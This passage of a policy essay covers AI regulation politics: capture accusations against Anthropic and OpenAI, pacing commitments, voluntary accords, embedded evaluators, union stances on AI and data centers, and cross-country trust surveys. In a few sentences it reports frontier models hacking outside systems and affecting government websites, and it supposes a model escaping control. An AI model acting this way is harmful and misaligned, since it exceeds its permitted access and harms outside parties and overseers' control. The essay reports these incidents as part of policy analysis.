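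An exemption does not fully address Sacks's objection, because the companies that outgrow it are the challengers the biggest developers have most reason to fear. Some safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify, and a law covering them would impose the costs Sacks describes. Large companies may also have more influence over the details. In August, the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others and produced a voluntary framework that it kept private, which annoyed smaller developers (Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

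The proposed waiting period is harder to explain as an attempt to burden rivals. Anthropic applies a shorter waiting period of its own only to models that advance the frontier. A law written the same way would hold back whichever company was ahead while the others caught up.

In September, Sacks had objected more simply that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without asking for anything in return, and that product liability, rather than an approval system, should discipline AI companies (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The companies reply that none of them can risk slowing down alone. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares their situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other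 gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1. A developer in this position can sincerely want a law that binds everyone and still race until it passes.

But members of a cartel face the same incentives. Each gains if they all hold back production, but is tempted to cheat. Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which may reassure investors but is also what a critic would expect a cartel to want. Unlike a cartel, which harms its customers, a slowdown benefits the public if the danger is real. Sacks doubts that it is, and told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Much of the argument about capture is therefore about the size of the risk. If the risk is as large as Amodei thinks, liability is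 also a weak deterrent, because no company could pay for the damage.

### What the warnings have cost so far

A company's warning is more credible if it requires sacrifices the company would not make unless it believed the warning. Anthropic has made some sacrifices. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. But the 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law, and Anthropic's share price was up about 8% in early trading after the news (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, citing Reuters). Investors apparently did not expect the commitments to hurt the company much, though other news may have moved the price.

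Some people who want stricter rules were unimpressed. Häggström was nearly speechless at how inadequate he found the 14 days (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). Neither critic has an obvious interest in protecting Anthropic from competitors, so the calls for limits don't come only from people who might profit from them.

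Anthropic once committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it substantially rewrote that policy, mainly on the grounds that the risk depends on what all developers do (GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). A skeptic can conclude that the company keeps its promises only until they become too burdensome, but a supporter of regulation can reply that this is why promises need the force of law.

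OpenAI's position is less clear. Brockman co-wrote the November memo on shared limits, but he is also a major donor to Leading the Future, the super PAC network that favors light regulation.

### How people hear a distrusted messenger

Distrust of AI companies can increase or reduce demand for regulation. Democratic Representative Ro Khanna told Axios, "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe", which is an argument for rules on the companies' conduct. Republican Senator Bernie Moreno distrusts the companies' warnings, and complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary" (Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*).

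In the earlier formula, *r*(1 − *f*)*g*, Khanna's kind of distrust lowers *f*, the chance that a company behaves well, which makes a rule more valuable. Moreno's kind lowers *r*, the possible harm, which makes a rule less valuable. If *f* is 0.4 and *g* is 0.5, a voter who puts *r* at 100 values the rule at 30. If she decides that the companies exaggerate the harm and lowers *r* to 30, the value falls to 9, below the assumed cost of 10.

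A dispute in October shows how it can matter who proposes a safety bill. Anthropic drafted one that defined an AI catastrophe as one causing at least 50 deaths, and Curi reports that this drew a backlash. SB 53 has almost the same threshold. People may have objected to the draft because a company wrote it, but the Hugging Face hack had also shown, since SB 53, how much a narrow definition can leave out. The draft would also have preempted state laws, and Anthropic had said it would accept preemption only alongside rigorous federal rules. Officials had another reason for suspicion, because Amodei had attended a White House meeting in late September without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models affected government websites. Anthropic says it briefed the government once its reviews were complete.

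Commentators on the left were also suspicious. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026), published in The New Republic, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. When OpenAI published a policy framework, most of the early commentary focused on why the company had written it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). That left less attention for whether the framework would work.

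Researchers could measure this effect with a source-cue experiment, in which people read the same proposal with different endorsers. None of the AI experiments described so far did this. The closest, Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country study, varied who would develop the rules rather than who endorsed them.

Research on other industries suggests that voters can learn from a company's position without trusting the company. In *Shortcuts versus Encyclopedias* (1994), the political scientist Arthur Lupia studied California's 1988 vote on five competing insurance measures. Voters who knew little about the measures voted much like well-informed voters if they knew what the insurance industry wanted. AI companies' positions are harder to use as a guide because the companies are asking for rules on themselves.

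Researchers could test how endorsements affect support for frontier safety rules by telling people that a bill requiring outside audits is endorsed by an AI developer, a federal agency, university scientists or a union, or by naming no endorser. They could also tell some people that the developer would lose money under the bill. If about 70% of people supported the bill with no endorsement, each version would need roughly 1,300 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in support.

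### Employees and executives

Employees who risk their jobs to warn about their own company should be more credible than its executives. Such warnings have sometimes been right. In September, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Employees also sometimes want stricter limits than their employers do. VandeHei and Allen write that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely.

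"Pacing the Frontier" is a poor test of whether people trust employees more than executives, because both signed it. Willison lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers, who by then numbered 1,324. Many employees also own shares, so they could benefit from a rule that protects their company from competitors.

Resigning is a greater sacrifice than signing a statement, but people who resign can still face suspicion. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Surveys have measured trust in AI executives and independent scientists, but none described here asked about employees who speak out. A source-cue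 experiment could include a current employee and one who had resigned among the sources it tests.

### When voluntary commitments replace law

Companies can also weaken demand for a law by appearing to solve the problem themselves. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this by telling voters, environmental activists and government officials, three groups that often demand environmental rules, about companies' voluntary environmental programs. Even fairly modest programs made all three groups less likely to seek stricter regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

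The formula suggests that a voluntary program's effect on support for a law depends on how many developers join. With *r* still at 100 and *g* at 0.5, a program might raise the chance that a participating developer behaves well from 0.4 to 0.85. If every developer joins, the value of a law falls from 30 to 7.5, and a voter no longer supports it at a cost of 10. If only half join, the average chance is 0.625 and the law is worth 18.75, so she still supports it.

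The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closer to this condition than most voluntary programs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, and mentions possible future laws. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The vice president said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

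The administration already opposed strict rules, so the accord may have given it a justification for its position without changing its mind. The accord seems to have satisfied voters less. October's poll in Iowa and Ohio still found strong support for government safety testing, though many respondents had probably never heard of the accord.

Self-regulation may also give campaigners a reason to keep up the pressure. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a company that regulates itself to prevent public regulation, and activists who start and continue boycotts to make public regulation more likely.

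### Evaluators inside the companies

The outside evaluators who were given access to Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026 could reduce demand for a law in the same way. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organizations, which can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

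The findings of Malhotra and colleagues give little reason to expect these arrangements alone to reduce demand for regulation, because the arrangements involve only two companies rather than nearly the whole industry. Amodei also wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier developer, whereas companies often adopt voluntary programs to avoid a requirement. Regardless of Amodei's intent, a legislator could still decide that the problem is already being dealt with.

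Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, while METR's staff depend on an agreement with the company they evaluate. If a company ended such an agreement after a damaging report, legislators would have a strong argument for making access compulsory. Even without a dispute, these agreements could make a law easier to pass, because companies that already admit evaluators have less reason to oppose a requirement and may want it to apply to their competitors.

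## Where unions and AI safety advocates agree and where they part

A union that supports a safety rule, such as audits, is less likely than an AI developer to be suspected of trying to hurt competitors. Union support could also be very influential, because the AFL-CIO alone brings together 65 unions with nearly 15 million workers. But most of unions' own demands are about employers rather than frontier models.

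### What unions ask for

The AFL-CIO launched its Workers First Initiative on AI on October 15, 2025. *AFL-CIO Launches Workers First Initiative on AI*, published by the human resources association SHRM, describes it as the labor movement's first comprehensive attempt to set principles for AI at work. The federation wants stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, copyright protection, better job training, a role for workers in AI research, transparency, careful government purchasing, and protection of civil rights and democracy.

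The AFL-CIO's *Principles to Protect Workers* (2025) calls for a person to review automated decisions and for workers to be able to appeal decisions about their schedules, discipline, pay, hiring and firing. Employers would have to give notice before cutting jobs. The federation also wants AI systems tested before and during use, and both AI companies and employers held liable for harm.

Delegates to the AFL-CIO's June 2026 convention in Minneapolis adopted a set of principles on AI in *Resolution 7* (2026). Some of the language could come from a campaigner for frontier safety rules, such as the resolve to stop "Big Tech billionaires from recklessly unleashing untested and potentially dangerous technologies". The delegates demanded worker-protection laws in every state, a stronger safety net, and a duty for employers to bargain over AI. They did not call for outside audits of frontier models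 or for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The convention also called for "worker-centered AI safety guardrails", according to North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention*. The demand is in a resolution on health care and workplace safety that also covers heat illness, asbestos and violence at work. When union leaders say "AI safety", they often mean the safety of people who work with AI.

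State bills backed by unions have the same focus. According to the New Jersey AFL-CIO's campaign website, FAIR Act NJ, the Fair AI Regulations Act would stop employers from using AI to spy on workers outside working hours and protect workers from discrimination by AI. In New York, labor leaders urged Governor Hochul to sign a bill that would make private employers report how AI is affecting the workforce (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

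California offers better evidence of what unions put first, because union officials could withhold support from a possible presidential candidate and used that influence to press for workplace AI rules. In February 2026, officials from Nevada and other early presidential primary states told Governor Newsom that he would have to be tougher on AI if he wanted their support in 2028. Bloomberg Law's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026) reports that they wanted him to limit AI's role in the workplace and prevent job losses from automation. On September 30, Newsom signed workplace AI bills sponsored by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which declared victory. A year earlier, he had vetoed SB 7, the bill against relying solely on software to fire people. The threat may have changed his mind, though the bills and public opinion had changed too.

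Unions also want the industry to pay for the disruption it causes. The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and the Teamsters praised a bill by Senator Mark Kelly that would fund job training and a stronger safety net for displaced workers. Supporters quoted in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) say a tax on large technology companies would cover the cost. But AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler told Semafor she was skeptical of another way to share the gains, in which leading AI companies would give the government part of their equity.

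At the end of October, the AFL-CIO was writing an AI bill, Stanciuc reported. Shuler said "data centers will be built", so the bill is unlikely to include a construction moratorium. Policy briefs the federation's Tech Institute co-wrote with other groups give some idea of its priorities. One proposes better unemployment insurance. Another, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, appeared on November 30 and recommends the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to form unions and bargain collectively. If the AFL-CIO's bill resembles these briefs, it will focus on the workplace, and campaigners for frontier safety rules would have to persuade the federation to add provisions on frontier models.

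### Which instruments would serve both groups

Unions and AI safety advocates often ask for laws with the same name that would do different things.

| Instrument | Frontier safety version | Union version | Serves both groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Developers report critical safety incidents | Employers report AI's effects on their workforce | Not as written |
| Whistleblower protection | Protects developers' employees who warn of catastrophic danger | Protects workers who report harms or misuse of AI | **Yes** |
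| Outside audits | Independent experts test frontier models and check safeguards | Testing before and during use, without specifying who does it | **Partly** |
| Liability | Developers are liable for severe harm | AI companies and employers are liable for harm to workers and the public | **Yes** |
| Licensing | Officials approve frontier models before development or release | No general license, but the AFT would bar products that fail its standards from schools | Very little |
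| Limits on training | Waiting periods, caps or a pause | No training on creative work without consent and payment | No |
| Limits on replacing staff | None | Bargaining over AI, notice of job cuts, human operators in driverless vehicles | Unions only |

Whistleblower protection is the easiest goal for unions and AI safety advocates to share. The AFL-CIO wants it for private and public sector workers who report harms and misuse of AI. A law that broad would protect both a nurse who reports a faulty diagnostic tool and an OpenAI engineer who reports a hidden test result. SB 53 protects only some of a developer's employees, and only for certain disclosures. The broader version would help safety advocates without taking anything from unions.

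Both groups also want liability, but they might disagree about when it should apply. A worker who loses her job because of a software error can show what happened and estimate her lost wages. But nobody could sue over a frontier model that only came close to causing a disaster. Safety advocates therefore have a reason to want penalties for carelessness before any harm occurs, while a union may settle for a right to sue afterwards.

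Unions and AI safety advocates can both call for testing but want different tests. An auditor can check a hiring program for discrimination by comparing its decisions about similar applicants. Testing whether a frontier model can help with a pathogen requires biologists and access to the model without its usual safeguards. One law could require both tests, but a legislature short of money could fund only one. If it funded the hiring audit, a union that had asked only for "testing" could accept that as meeting its demand.

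Unions and AI safety advocates both want limits on training, but those limits have little in common. A developer could meet the unions' demand by paying every novelist whose books it used and still train a model that escapes its control. A company could also stay within a safety cap on computing power while training on pirated books.

Government purchasing, which the table omits, might be a useful place for unions and AI safety advocates to cooperate. The AFL-CIO does not want public money spent on unsafe AI systems. Public agencies could serve both groups without a new licensing requirement if they bought frontier models only from developers that admit outside auditors. This policy would have little effect on a developer that didn't need government customers.

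The limits on replacing staff are the hardest for safety advocates to adopt, because they can conflict with evidence on safety. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that the Teamsters want to keep robotaxis and autonomous trucks off the road unless they have a human "safety operator". Union vice president Peter Finn says the vehicles remove drivers at the expense of public safety. The companies reply that human drivers should not be kept once the technology is safer, because too many people die in crashes. If the companies are right about a particular vehicle, the rule would protect jobs without making the road safer.

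### Joint letters

Unions and safety groups have signed several letters together, but a letter signed by both may include only one side's demand.

The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) reproduces a letter about AI and workers that 40 organizations sent to Congress in April 2026. The signers included the AFL-CIO, the AFT and the Service Employees International Union (SEIU). Encode AI, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, also signed, as did Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group that supports frontier safety rules. The Future of Life Institute, known for the 2023 letter demanding a pause in AI development, added its name after the 2026 letter went to Congress.

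The letter is mostly about employers. It warns of discrimination, surveillance and economic instability, and asks for minimum federal protections that states can exceed. It cites polls in favor of AI safety measures but does not ask Congress to test frontier models or require incident reports. The safety groups were therefore supporting a union demand, which may have earned them some goodwill but does not show that the unions would support the safety groups' demands.

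Opposition to preemption has brought the groups together more often. In June 2025, the AFL-CIO and many of its unions asked the Senate to reject the moratorium on state AI laws. Their reasons included surveillance of workers, firing by algorithm, manipulation of prices and wages, and deepfakes (AFL-CIO, 2025). That November, when Congress considered adding preemption to a defense bill, Shuler wrote to representatives that preemption would let AI developers operate "without meaningful oversight or enforceable safeguards". Her examples of harm again came mainly from the workplace (AFL-CIO, 2025), and she cited Gallup's poll on AI safety rules as evidence of public support.

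The unions opposed preemption alongside safety groups because it threatened workplace laws too. If Congress preempted only state laws on frontier models and left states free to regulate employers, most of the reasons the AFL-CIO gave would no longer apply.

The Great American AI Act, which paired federal audits with a three-year freeze on state laws, nearly tested this. The freeze covered laws on how companies develop AI but not on how people use it, which in theory left room for many workplace rules. The presidents of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions still answered "Hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, echoing the AFL-CIO.

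Some of these unions endorsed reasons for refusing that are more favorable to frontier safety rules than a lack of interest in audits of frontier models would be. More than 100 organizations signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter to congressional leaders. The signers included the AFT, the SEIU, the Communications Workers of America, the Writers Guild of America West and AFSCME, the largest union of state and local government workers. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, also signed.

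The signers argued that no clear line separates developing AI from using it. To stop a model from helping a user build a biological weapon, a company has to train it differently, so a state rule against such help would also regulate development. Companies could make the same argument about a rule against discrimination. They might lose in court, but the cost of the case could deter a state attorney general from enforcing the law.

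The signers called the bill's proposals on audits and enforcement legitimate and wanted Congress to consider them without preemption. They also objected that the bill would not make any company "keep a dangerous product off the market", a requirement that would go further than a disclosure law like SB 53. Of these letters, this one shows the clearest support for frontier safety rules from a group of American unions. But it covers child safety, deepfakes, biased lending and self-driving cars as well as biological weapons, and a union could sign it without putting audits ahead of a workplace bill.

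### When a union backs a frontier rule

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA went further in September 2024, when it urged Newsom to sign SB 1047. The bill addressed severe harm from frontier models and offered no special benefit to the union's members, such as protection for their voices or faces.

SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047 after the legislature had already passed it, so the union did not have to spend months lobbying for the bill. The union had also supported two bills against unauthorized digital copies of performers, which Newsom signed 12 days before he vetoed SB 1047. This shows that a union can support frontier safety rules alongside its own demands. But SAG-AFTRA did not have to choose between the bills, so it is unclear which it would give up if a governor offered to sign only one.

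AFT president Randi Weingarten has used stronger language about catastrophe than most union leaders. In September 2026, she said that warnings of AI agents dominating or even extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'*. She called on policymakers to respond. The OpenAI hacks and Amodei's warning about swarms of agents had recently been in the news, so union leaders evidently notice frontier risks when the public does.

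AFT president Weingarten's warning does not commit her union to supporting a bill. *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a resolution the union adopted two months earlier, calls for democratic oversight of AI's development as well as its use, but its detailed demands cover bargaining, schools, the environment and a "tech tax". The AFT would ban companion chatbots for children under 16, bar technology companies that fail its safety and privacy standards from schools, and set up a research consortium without industry funding. It did not ask for audits of frontier models or limits on training them. If its next resolution did, Weingarten's warning would look like the start of a change in policy rather than a reaction to the news.

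### Construction work and the moratorium

Data centers have split unions more openly than any frontier safety bill. In April 2026, about half a dozen union leaders joined Senator Sanders at an event where he called for his proposed moratorium on data center construction. In Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*, Shuler calls the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous". Yet only the leaders of National Nurses United and the Association of Flight Attendants explicitly supported a slowdown at the event, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026).

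The nurses' union formally endorsed the bill. The flight attendants' position is less clear. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) lists them among the bill's backers, but Bloomberg Law reported in June that they had not formally endorsed it. Their president, Sara Nelson, said the AFL-CIO's convention resolution fell short.

Weingarten stood beside Sanders too, but later said that the AFT was calling for safeguards, not a moratorium. The American Association of University Professors, an AFT affiliate, had endorsed the bill, but Weingarten said she was deferring to the AFL-CIO. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* reports that state federation leaders also rejected the moratorium at the AFL-CIO's convention. The convention instead demanded that companies build and operate data centers with union labor and pay their fair share of energy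 and water costs.

Unions had to choose between demands, because the Sanders bill used the halt in construction to press for both AI safety standards and worker protection. Most union leaders who spoke about it would not risk construction jobs to gain that leverage. Some may also have thought the bill had no chance in a Republican Congress, in which case endorsing it would have angered the building trades for nothing.

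The building trades have a lot to lose if data center construction slows. Data centers account for only 2.3% of American construction spending, according to Bloomberg Law, but they have been growing while other construction has declined. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that private nonresidential construction spending, excluding data centers, was down nearly 8% in June from a year earlier. In July, data centers accounted for all of the growth in nonresidential construction. Construction workers often go unemployed between projects, so a few large sites can spare them months without pay.

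In May, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers urged its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban on building data centers. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March and a labor agreement in April for a data center campus that Oracle and OpenAI are building in Michigan. It also has a partnership with Microsoft. Unions for electricians and plumbers later joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in an alliance to oppose moratoriums. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the alliance wants to work with governments on standards for data centers, so its members do accept some regulation of them.

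The companies get political help in return. Fortune (2026) reported that union members attend council meetings and answer complaints about noise, water and electricity more bluntly than technology executives do. Unions also have influence with Democrats, who will find it harder to ignore electricians who helped elect them than a lobbyist for OpenAI. In Pennsylvania, state senator Katie Muth struggled to win fellow Democrats' support for her data center bill because it competed with a union-backed bill that she considered weaker. She told Fortune that the unions "don't want to promote anything that would impede data center development".

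AFSCME has taken a different view. Its members work for state and local governments, which may lose tax revenue when they subsidize data centers. *Data Centers* (2026), a resolution from AFSCME's August convention, says the union and its affiliates should consider supporting state and local moratoriums where appropriate. The reasons it gives include water use, electricity costs, subsidies and local control. Even the unions most willing to stop construction may therefore be acting for reasons unrelated to frontier models.

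### An electrician and an office workers' leader

Two union officials made the disagreement public in late summer. In August, Don Slaiman, political coordinator of IBEW Local 26 in the Washington area, wrote in The New York Times that the public should support data centers. He argued that people want to keep streaming movies, banking online and talking to chatbots, and that these services need data centers. The construction boom in Northern Virginia has also greatly increased the local's working hours and let it take on hundreds of new apprentices.

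Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union (OPEIU), replied in The Guardian in September that unions must unite against data center construction because of the technology it makes possible. An electrician paid to build a data center in Virginia may be helping to replace an office worker in Ohio, and on this view a labor movement must weigh the office worker's loss against the electrician's wages.

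Slaiman's argument is strongest against people who want the services but not the data centers. It is weaker as a defense of the current boom, because streaming and online banking worked before companies started building at this pace and would keep working under a moratorium on new construction. The weakness in Turner's argument is that electricians would have to give up work now for a benefit that would go mainly to other people, and that they might never see if companies built the data centers abroad or with non-union labor.

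Each official's position was predictable from their members' jobs, and neither argument depends on whether OpenAI is honest. Arthur Wheaton, a labor scholar at Cornell, told Bomey that unions will never all agree because "One loses, the other might gain."

### Teachers, training and retirement savings

The AFT shows that a union can work with AI developers and still criticize them. In 2025 it set up the National Academy for AI Instruction with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. That September, two local union leaders in New York complained in MORE Caucus' *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten* (2025) that the academy had started "with little input from rank-and-file members", though they thought it had potential.

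The partnership has not stopped the AFT from asking for restrictions. In May 2026, Weingarten called for limits on AI tools for students and much less use of screens in schools. Sparks (2026) contrasts this with the union's wish for a "seat at the table" with technology companies less than a year earlier. The July resolution calls for research free of industry funding, but a few sections later it still promotes the academy as a trusted source of training. In an earlier statement published by the AFT, Weingarten said that people should use AI as a tool. A developer could accept that position more easily than a limit on training.

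Retirement savings give workers another interest in the industry's success. Mills Rodrigo points out that many workers' savings depend on a stock market that AI companies have driven up. If a pension fund held 20% of its assets in companies whose value depends on AI, and a strict law cut the value of those shares by a quarter, the fund would lose 5% of its value. A rule requiring incident reports would be unlikely to have that effect, but a long ban on training might.

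Pension funds could also give unions some influence over developers, because shareholders can vote and propose resolutions. The AFL-CIO resolved in June to use pension capital to support worker-friendly investments. In principle, it could also ask companies to accept outside audits, but fund trustees must protect members' retirement income and could not use the money simply to fund a campaign.

### Why members' distrust need not decide a union's position

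A union mainly represents its members as workers. Members elect leaders to protect their wages and jobs, and may vote them out if those jobs disappear. The leaders therefore care less about members' opinions of an AI developer than about how the developer affects members' work.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce the positions described above. Suppose a federation has 100 members, of whom 20 build data centers.

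| Proposed rule | Value to each of the 80 other members | Value to each of the 20 builders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on data centers | +$100 | −$5,000 | −$92,000 |
| Outside audits of frontier models | +$100 | $0 | +$8,000 |
| Limits on automated dismissal | +$1,000 | +$100 | +$82,000 |

Four out of five union members would gain from the moratorium, but leaders who weigh how much each person has at stake would oppose it. They would sign a letter asking for outside audits, which harm no member. But they would send their lobbyists to push for the limits on automated dismissal, which are worth ten times as much to the members overall.

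This order could stay the same even if all 100 members distrusted OpenAI. Distrust would matter if it made members value the audits much more, for example after an incident that harmed many people. It might also make them value the rule on dismissals more if they suspected that the software was unfair.

A construction union can work with OpenAI without trusting it, because a labor agreement gives the union ways to enforce the company's promises. An electrician can believe that OpenAI would hide a dangerous test result and still be confident that she will be paid on time.

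The conflict over data centers need not extend to all frontier safety rules. Testing models and protecting whistleblowers do not take work away from electricians, and the building trades are campaigning against moratoriums, not audits. Limits on training threaten them more, because developers that train less may order fewer data centers. Safety advocates who want the support of unions as a whole would therefore do better to start with audits, liability and whistleblower protection than with a cap on computing power.

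Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) suggests a more ambitious alliance. It argues that public opposition to AI has put construction unions in a good position to make demands of AI companies on safety, job protection and profit sharing. This is plausible because the companies need the unions' political help. But the demands have force only if the unions would withhold that help when a company refused, and electricians would then be risking their own work for a safeguard that protects everyone. The partnerships the building trades have announced concern training and construction jobs.

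### What a durable coalition would look like

One sign of a durable coalition would be a union that committed scarce resources to a frontier safety rule. It could make support for outside audits a condition of endorsing a candidate, as the officials from early primary states did with workplace rules. It could also assign lobbyists to an audit bill for a whole session, or name the rule in a convention resolution that its leaders would have to defend to members.

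The coalition would also have to survive an offer that suited only one side. Suppose a committee chair agreed to strict limits on automated dismissal if unions dropped their demand for audits of frontier models. If the unions refused, that would show the coalition was strong. Safety groups should face the same test, since a union would have little reason to trust a partner that got federal audits by accepting preemption of the workplace laws the union's members had won.

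The AFL-CIO's own bill may provide early evidence of how firmly unions support AI safety rules. If the bill combines protection for dismissed workers with audits of frontier models, the test will be whether the federation keeps the audits when legislators ask it to shorten the bill. Support from the building trades for a rule that OpenAI opposed would be even stronger evidence, because those unions would be risking a relationship that brings them work.

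Another test is a bill already before Congress. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) argues that the bill would speed up data center construction in exchange for token protection of electricity customers, while overriding state, local and tribal powers over the industry. AI Now is a critic of large technology companies, and the bill's sponsors would no doubt describe the bill differently. If AI Now is right, the bill would bring construction unions more work but also impose the kind of preemption that the AFL-CIO has opposed three times since 2025. AFSCME wants communities to keep control over data centers. The AFL-CIO could oppose the bill only by turning down work for some of its most powerful members, which it did not have to do when it fought preemption of state AI laws.

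## Trust and labor politics in other countries

American unions put workplace rules first, but most American workers have no union and no legal say over the software their employer buys. Unions in some other countries have more power. German employees can elect representatives whose agreement a company needs before it introduces software that monitors staff, and European unions lobby for EU laws that cover 27 countries. If strong worker representation turns distrust of AI companies into frontier safety rules, it should do so in Germany and the EU.

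### Trust in AI, companies and governments

International surveys measure several kinds of trust, and a country can rank high on one and low on another. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, which a University of Melbourne team conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. The consulting firm KPMG partly funded it. In advanced economies, 39% of people trusted AI systems, compared with 57% in emerging economies.

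The survey also asked how confident people were in various institutions to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. Moderate confidence counts as neutral in the table's net confidence figures.

| | High | Moderate | Low | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big technology companies, advanced economies | 30% | 34% | 36% | −6 |
| Big technology companies, emerging economies | 55% | 29% | 16% | +39 |
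| Government, advanced economies | 26% | 32% | 42% | −16 |
| Government, emerging economies | 39% | 26% | 35% | +4 |

Technology companies did better than governments in both groups, but Ipsos seems to find the opposite. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that in a 2025 survey of 30 countries, 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, but only 48% trusted companies that use AI to keep their data safe. The surveys are compatible because Gillespie and colleagues asked about governments that build and use AI, while Ipsos asked about governments that regulate it. A Spaniard may doubt that her tax office could run a chatbot properly and still want the state to inspect Google's. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* treats agencies' own use of AI as a separate question and finds that most people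 are skeptical of it.

The Ipsos question about companies is also about privacy, so it is weak evidence of whether people believe an AI developer's safety tests. In the 2026 survey of 32 countries, an average of 47% trusted companies with their data. In Britain, 37% did, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that Americans had the least trust in their own government to regulate AI of any nationality in the 2025 survey, at 31%. Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%) were nearly as low, and Singapore was highest at 81%. But when Pew asked Americans a similar question that spring, 44% trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. The 13-point difference between the two American results is larger than the gap Ipsos found between the United States and France, so comparisons between countries are safest within a single survey.

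Pew Research Center (2025) also found that across 25 countries, a median of 53% of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Most leading frontier developers are American or Chinese, so people elsewhere depend heavily on supervision by governments they trust less than the EU. This may be one reason 76% of people in the Melbourne survey wanted international laws on AI.

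### Whether distrust is an English-speaking problem

Laughlin describes distrust of AI as "almost entirely concentrated in the English-speaking developed world". The evidence is Morning Consult's tracking of net trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries. Net trust averaged 9.7 in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and about 41 in the other 24.

Many of those 24 countries are much poorer, including Nigeria (80) and India (73). A fairer comparison is with the eight of them that the International Monetary Fund classes as advanced economies: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Sweden, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Their average is about 23, so more than half of the 31-point gap is between advanced economies and the rest, regardless of language. Trust in ChatGPT was lower in Sweden and the Netherlands (about 10 each) than in the United States (18) or Britain (11).

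The trend does not split neatly by language either. In the year to April 2026, net trust in ChatGPT fell in the United States, Canada and Australia but rose by 4.6 points in Britain, the same increase as in Sweden. Trust in Google's Gemini rose in all four English-speaking countries.

### Why the country rankings are uncertain

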